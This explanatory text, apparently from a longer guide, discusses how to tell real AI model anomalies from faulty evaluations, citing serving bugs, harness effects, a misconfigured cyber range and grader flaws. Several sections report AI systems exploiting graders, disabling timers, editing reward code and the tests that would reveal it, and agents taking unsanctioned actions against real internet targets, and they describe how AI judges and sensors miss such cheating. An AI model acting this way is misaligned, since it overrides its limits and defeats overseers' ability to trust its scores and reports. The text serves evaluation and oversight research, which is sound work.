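- If it judges the prompt harmful, the odds change by a factor of 0.914 / 0.141 = 6.5, and the probability rises to 42%.

With the 0.5% dismissal limit from the inspection example, neither answer settles the case. After a "harmless" answer, one more result would be enough to dismiss the case if that result were slightly more than twice as likely for a harmless prompt as for an attack.

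The verifier writes down what each possible cause of the alarm predicts, then tests each prediction. If drift caused the alarm, the old model should give the same prompt a score of about 1.6. If the typing errors caused it, correcting them should lower the score to an ordinary level. If the probe is reacting to the subject, other questions about past break-ins that experts have judged harmless should score about as high. That last result would weaken the alarm as evidence, but it would not clear this user, because attackers also ask about past break-ins.

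| Verdict | Instrument check | Language model's reading | Test of a named cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact: drift | About 151 of 1,000 stored prompts reach the threshold | Harmless | The old model gives a score of about 1.6 |
| Benign structure: typing errors | About 10 of 1,000 | Harmless | The score falls when the spelling is corrected |
| Benign structure: security topic | About 10 of 1,000 | Harmless | Known harmless questions on the subject score as high, and a reviewer finds no request for help with an attack |
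| Genuine anomaly | About 10 of 1,000, or the prompt also exceeds the re-set threshold | Harmful | The score stays high after spelling corrections, and a reviewer finds a request for help with an attack |
| Unresolved | Either result | Disagrees with the other evidence | No predicted change occurs, or several explanations fit |

More than one row may apply. Suppose the stored prompts show drift, the old model gives the prompt a score of 1.6, and the language model still classifies the prompt as harmful. The probe's alarm was an artifact, but the language model's classification is a separate reason for concern. The verifier should repair the threshold and keep the case open until someone has examined the user's request.

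## How can unusual behaviour be told from a faulty evaluation?

Someone who cannot see a model's activations can still notice that its answers have got worse, or that it has passed a test that every earlier model failed. The model may have changed, but a chain of software produces each answer or score, and a fault anywhere in that chain can look like a change in the model.

### Six parts that can fail

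Advanced models often work as agents, acting through software tools over many steps. Serving software runs the model on a company's chips and picks each token partly at random, so two runs with the same setup can end differently. A prompt contains the model's instructions. A harness, the program around the model, uses the tools to carry out the model's actions in a test environment, such as a simulated office network. It also controls what information from earlier steps is available to the model. A grader, which can be a program, a person or another model, turns the result into a score.

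| Part | Example of a fault | Check that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Serving software | Some requests go to a wrongly configured server | Send the same prompts to another server or type of chip |
| Prompt | One added line makes the answers worse | Remove one line at a time and rerun the test |
| Harness and tools | The harness deletes the model's notes | Keep the model and change only the harness |
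| Test environment | The agent can reach systems that should be closed to it | Have a person list what is reachable from the starting position |
| Random sampling | One lucky or unlucky run | Repeat the run many times |
| Grader | It rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones | Grade answers already known to be right or wrong |

People usually try repetition first because it is easy, but it only reduces error from random sampling. A broken grader will give the same wrong score every time. A few repeats may not reduce even sampling error enough. If a model gets 80% of 100 questions right, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so a drop to 75% on the next 100 is weak evidence of a real difference. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has released a tool called optstop that keeps running a test where the result is still uncertain and stops where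 the estimate is precise or stable enough.

### Why did Claude's answers get worse in August 2025?

In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three overlapping bugs in the serving software.

From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for an upcoming version that could process much longer texts. From 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. At about the same time, a change to the code that picks each token exposed an older fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. This fault sometimes removed the most probable next token from the list of candidates.

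The share of traffic affected by the misrouting depends heavily on what one counts:

| What is counted | Share affected |
|---|---:|
| Sonnet 4 requests, from 5 August | about 0.8% |
| Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August | 16% |
| Users of Claude Code, a programming tool, with at least one misrouted message | about 30% |
| Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon Bedrock, at the peak | 0.18% |
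| Requests through Google Cloud's Vertex AI | under 0.0004% |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) gives the same figure for the worst hour. The 0.8% and the 30% are compatible because people send many messages. If each message has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 45 messages has a 30% chance of at least one misrouted message. In practice the routing was "sticky", so a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. Some users therefore had repeated problems while others, asking the same model similar questions, noticed nothing.

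Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, which can easily happen when few requests are affected. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 60% when requests are misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, average accuracy falls by 0.16 percentage points. The standard error on 1,000 questions is about 1.3 points, so the drop is too small to detect. The test would need about 250,000 questions for the drop to be twice the standard error. If 16% of requests are misrouted, accuracy falls by 3.2 points, which 1,000 questions would probably reveal, but only if the test ran on the servers that customers were using. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on those systems. It also acknowledged that its tests were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

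The compiler fault was especially hard to pin down. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault came and went depending on whether debugging tools were on. Failing to reproduce a complaint was therefore poor evidence that the complaint was mistaken. A workaround from December 2024 had also been hiding the fault. Engineers removed the workaround in August, believing they had fixed the underlying cause, but they had fixed only a related one.

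Anthropic says early reports were difficult to distinguish from the ordinary variation in user feedback. The company began to investigate in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, when a routine change in how the system distributed requests sharply increased the misrouting. Nobody immediately connected the jump to the change. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, records that the company had identified the causes by 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September.

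On this account, Anthropic was slow to recognise a genuine problem, but it did not confidently explain away the evidence, as Perkin-Elmer did with Hubble's curved fringes. The account is the company's own, so it may be biased in its favour. It is supported, though, by the engineers' decision to reverse the change for Sonnet 4 even though they could not reproduce the compiler fault in that model, which is a sensible way to treat an unresolved case when the remedy takes little effort.

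### The complaints of April 2026

Seven months later Anthropic published a second postmortem, about Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes users reporting very different symptoms depending on when and how they used the tool. There were again three overlapping causes, but this time the serving software was sound. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists them:

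| Change | Part at fault | Introduced | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The default amount of reasoning fell from high to medium | Settings | 4 March | 7 April |
| The program deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn in some sessions, when it should have done so once | Harness | 26 March | 10 April |
| A new instruction told the model to keep its text short | Prompt | 16 April | 20 April |

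Anthropic could immediately confirm that its API, the direct connection that other companies' software uses, was unaffected. That check isolates the serving software well, but stopping there would have been a mistake, because the fact that the model had not changed did not explain why people were getting worse results. The complaints were a genuine anomaly for a customer asking whether the product had deteriorated, even though they were an artifact of the surrounding product for an engineer asking about the model.

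The company's staff did not reproduce the problem at first when they used the product themselves. They were often running a different version from the public one, and two unrelated experiments hid the harness bug in most of the sessions where they looked for it. Several weeks of testing had shown no sign of harm from the short-text instruction. Engineers found the damage only when they ran a wider set of evaluations and removed the prompt's lines one at a time. One evaluation then showed a 3% drop for two models.

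Fortune (2026) reports that some users complained of feeling "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. Anthropic says that it began investigating in early March and could not at first tell the reports from normal variation, which is almost exactly what it said about the previous August. These accounts are compatible, because a customer who reports a fault and hears for weeks that nobody can find it has little way of knowing whether the company is still looking.

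### One model, two scores

The harness can change a test result far more than any of these bugs did. ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize foundation, is a test of interactive puzzles with no stated rules or goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model select notes to carry forward. ARC Prize also records results with a "provider adapter", a setup adapted to one company's models.

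| | Standard harness | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

EconoTimes (2026) reports both figures for the older model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the newer model's 100%, and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's 70.3%.

Switching from the standard harness to the adapted one added 37.2 points to GPT-6 Astra's score and 29.7 to GPT-6.2 Astra's. OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the standard harness and 0.1 higher on the adapted one, where there was almost no room left to improve. A reader who compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the adapted harness with GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% on the standard one would wrongly conclude that the newer model was much worse.

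GPT-6 Astra's two runs differed in both setup and reasoning effort. The standard run used the maximum effort, so extra effort cannot explain why the adapted run scored higher.

Astra's score should be credited to the model and the harness together until somebody tests how much the harness contributes by running a weaker model with it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness alone, but a harness without a capable model would solve few puzzles, if any. Anybody who quotes the score should name both the model and the harness. It also helps to give the date, because Constantin reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch.

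The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, while the adapted score is a better guide to what OpenAI's customers could achieve with a good harness, the software around the model. Someone worried about dangerous abilities should look mainly at the higher score, since an attacker can build a harness too.

### What survives a known setup error?

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a large result from a test with a confirmed fault. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted weaknesses. An agent has to take administrative control of the network's research systems without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

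A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, according to the institute's technical report, which Zorz quotes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the models still had no login credentials. The institute calls this starting point "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold.

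When part of a test fails, a verifier can split the finding into separate claims and check which of them depended on that part. This is more useful than throwing the result out, or mentioning the error in a footnote and carrying on.

| Claim | What the extra access does to it |
|---|---|
| The models can take over the network from a foothold inside | Little, since the runs tested this |
| The models can break in from outside | A great deal, since the runs skipped this step |
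| The Astra models are better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol | Little, if Sol had the same access |
| A takeover costs about $168, GPT-6.2 Astra's median | An attack from outside would probably cost more |

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is the most useful evidence here because it serves as a control. If the misconfigured router had made the network easy, this older model should have got through at least once, but it never did. The misconfiguration therefore apparently doesn't explain the whole result. Nobody made this kind of comparison for the Hubble mirror. The control is imperfect, since Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

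The probability of a complete attack is

P(attack succeeds) = P(getting in) × P(taking control after getting in)

The 12 successes are evidence about the last term. If it were below 0.78, a run of 12 successes would happen less than 5% of the time. They don't measure P(getting in), however many times the institute repeats the test with the same router. The institute holds that the results support OpenAI's rating of the models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. One criterion for that rating is the ability to devise and carry out an end-to-end attack on a hardened target. The setup error weakens the evidence for "end-to-end" more than the evidence for the rest of the criterion. The next version of Zero Energy will test the two starting points separately, which should settle whether the models can carry out the attack end to end.

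The artifact can only have helped the models, because it gave them extra access. The effects of the test's other features are harder to judge. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and one of Windows' security features was off because it did not work well in the simulation. But the network was small and had no cloud systems, which left fewer ways in. The institute calls the result a floor for what the models can do. That is fair for their general ability, since a better harness or a larger budget might improve their results, but their score on this network could fall once the router is repaired.

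An incident from August 2026 also requires separating the models' behaviour from the effects of the evaluation's design. The AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models and found that in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberScoop quotes the institute as saying that its design choices "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, since it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters.

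An open connection explains how an agent could reach a stranger's computer, but not why it tried. No agent tried this in 112 runs of the same challenge, so the behaviour counts as a genuine anomaly that the setup made possible. Without the number of runs for each model, the counts do not show how much more prone Mythos 5 was to this behaviour.

If each run had the same 10-in-122 chance of such behaviour, ten new runs would show none of it 43% of the time. So a team that repeated the challenge ten times and never saw it would have no grounds for calling the original reports a fluke.

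### Did the model cheat, or was the test broken?

A grader can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one, and a reviewer needs an independent judgement of the answer to tell which has happened. If the answer is a computer program, the reviewer could run it on inputs that neither the model nor the grader has used.

| | The answer does the task | The answer does not do the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader accepts it** | Sound pass | False pass |
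| **Grader rejects it** | False failure | Sound failure |

A false failure is evidence that the test is faulty. A false pass is harder to interpret, because the model may have exploited the grader or made an honest mistake that the grader missed. The score is the same in both cases, so the reviewer has to read the transcript, which records everything the model did. It will show an ordinary attempt at the task if the model made an honest mistake, or the commands the model used if it searched for the scoring program and altered it.

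METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, published counts of such behaviour in June 2025. OpenAI's o3 exploited the grader in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broader set called HCAST. In one run, o3 was supposed to write a faster program. Instead, it found the answer the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and disabled a step the timer needed to work properly. Misunderstanding the task would not explain these actions.

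METR thought that the gap between the two sets arose largely because models could see the scoring code in RE-Bench. If so, the rate of cheating, like a score, depends partly on the setup. RE-Bench's exploitable graders were a fault in the test, but o3 still exploited them, so a reviewer who blames only the test or only the model will miss part of the problem. The counts may also be too low, because reviewers can count only the exploits they recognise.

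OpenAI measured the opposite error in February 2026. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks in which a model repairs real software and hidden tests grade the repair. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 tasks that o3 had often failed and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, was tests that required solution details the task description did not specify. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description did not mention.

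The 59.4% does not apply to the whole set, because the reviewers picked tasks with a high failure rate, among which broken tasks should be more common. Still, the broken tasks they found number about 82, or 16% of the 500. If the tests for those tasks reject correct repairs, a model that repaired everything correctly could score at most about 84%, and a higher score would be suspicious. A model can pass a test that demands an unstated detail by guessing the detail, remembering the published solution from its training data, or finding the hidden test.

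An evaluation can be designed to remove most of the ambiguity in advance. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini altered programming tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. An honest solution must then fail, and a pass means that the model either followed the faulty test against its instructions or interfered with the test. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version of the harder tasks. Stricter instructions reduced cheating considerably.

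### When an AI judge closes a real case

Nobody can read every transcript, so developers use language models to look for cheating. The ImpossibleBench tasks let developers measure how often these judges miss it, because every pass is a known case of cheating. The judges caught 86–89% of the cheating on short, self-contained programming problems, but only 42–65% on harder tasks that involved larger pieces of real software and were closer to professional work.

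Suppose that a judge catches 50% of cheating and flags 5% of honest work. For a transcript with a 10% chance of cheating, a verdict of "no problem" lowers the probability only to

0.10 × 0.50 / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 5.5%

That is not nearly enough to dismiss the case under the 0.5% limit from the inspection example. A judge that caught 87% of cheating would bring the figure down to 1.5%, still above the limit. Asking several similar judges helps less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Newer judges may do better than those of 2025, but they also have to catch cheating by newer models.

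An otherwise good judge can wrongly dismiss an anomaly because it lacks context. The harness bug in Claude Code passed several human and automated reviews before its release. Anthropic later had two of its models review the same code changes. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the other code repositories needed to understand the change, and Opus 4.6 did not. One bug cannot establish an error rate, and the engineers knew there was a bug to find when they set up the comparison. Still, the company thought the missing context important enough to start supplying it in its reviews.

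An evaluation team can run an injection test on its own judge by planting known exploits in transcripts. It should use long, messy transcripts as well as short ones, because results on simple problems alone would have made these judges look much safer than they were.

### Sensors that agree because the system altered them

An AI system that can act on the world can also interfere with the instruments that measure it, which researchers call measurement tampering. This undermines the usual advice to check a second instrument, because a system that can fake one reading may be able to fake several.

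Suppose three sensors check whether a task succeeded, and each wrongly reports success in 5% of failures. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in 0.05³ of failures, or about one in 8,000. Now suppose that in 1% of failures the system alters all three to report success. The chance of three false reports rises to about one in 100. Adding seven more sensors of the same kind would barely lower that rate if the system could alter those too.

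Fabien Roger and colleagues built the first large test of this problem in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They made four text datasets, pairing each text with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. One dataset simulates a diamond in a vault, much like Christiano's thought experiment. A detector learns from a trusted set without tampering and a larger set that may contain tampering, where only the measurements are known. It then has to distinguish real successes from faked ones among cases where every measurement is positive.

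By design, the sensors agree in every case scored in this test, so a detector that relied on their agreement would have an AUROC of 0.5. A detector can instead use cases where tampering only partly worked. If two sensors report success and the third does not, something has gone wrong, and the detector can learn what such cases look like inside the model. It can then search for the same signs where all three readings are positive. Methods of this kind beat simple alternatives on most of the four collections, but none reached the best performance possible. They also depend on partial failures, which a model that always altered every sensor would not produce.

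In those collections, the researchers wrote the tampering into the data. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) showed that a model could start tampering unprompted. They trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious kinds of cheating, then gave it access to the code that computed its own reward. It altered that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, although nobody had trained it to. In 7 of the 45, it also edited the tests that would have revealed the change. A model without the earlier training never altered the code in 100,000 trials.

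The experiment does not show that tampering is common, since the rate was only 0.14% even after training designed to encourage it. The seven cases matter more for a verifier, because an engineer who had looked at the reward and then at the tests would have seen two false results that agreed. METR's example of o3 and the timer came a year later, from a commercial model that nobody had deliberately trained to cheat.

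More sensors help only if the agent cannot tamper with at least one of them. An engineer can keep a copy of the grader on a machine that the agent cannot write to, run it on the finished work, and compare the two scores. If the task is to make a program fast, the engineer can time it with a clock on another computer. If the scores differ by more than they do on honest work, the original grader may have been altered or may be faulty, and the transcript should help to show which. Checking is much harder when the agent's work is a change to an outside system that it still controls, because there may be no finished object to measure separately.
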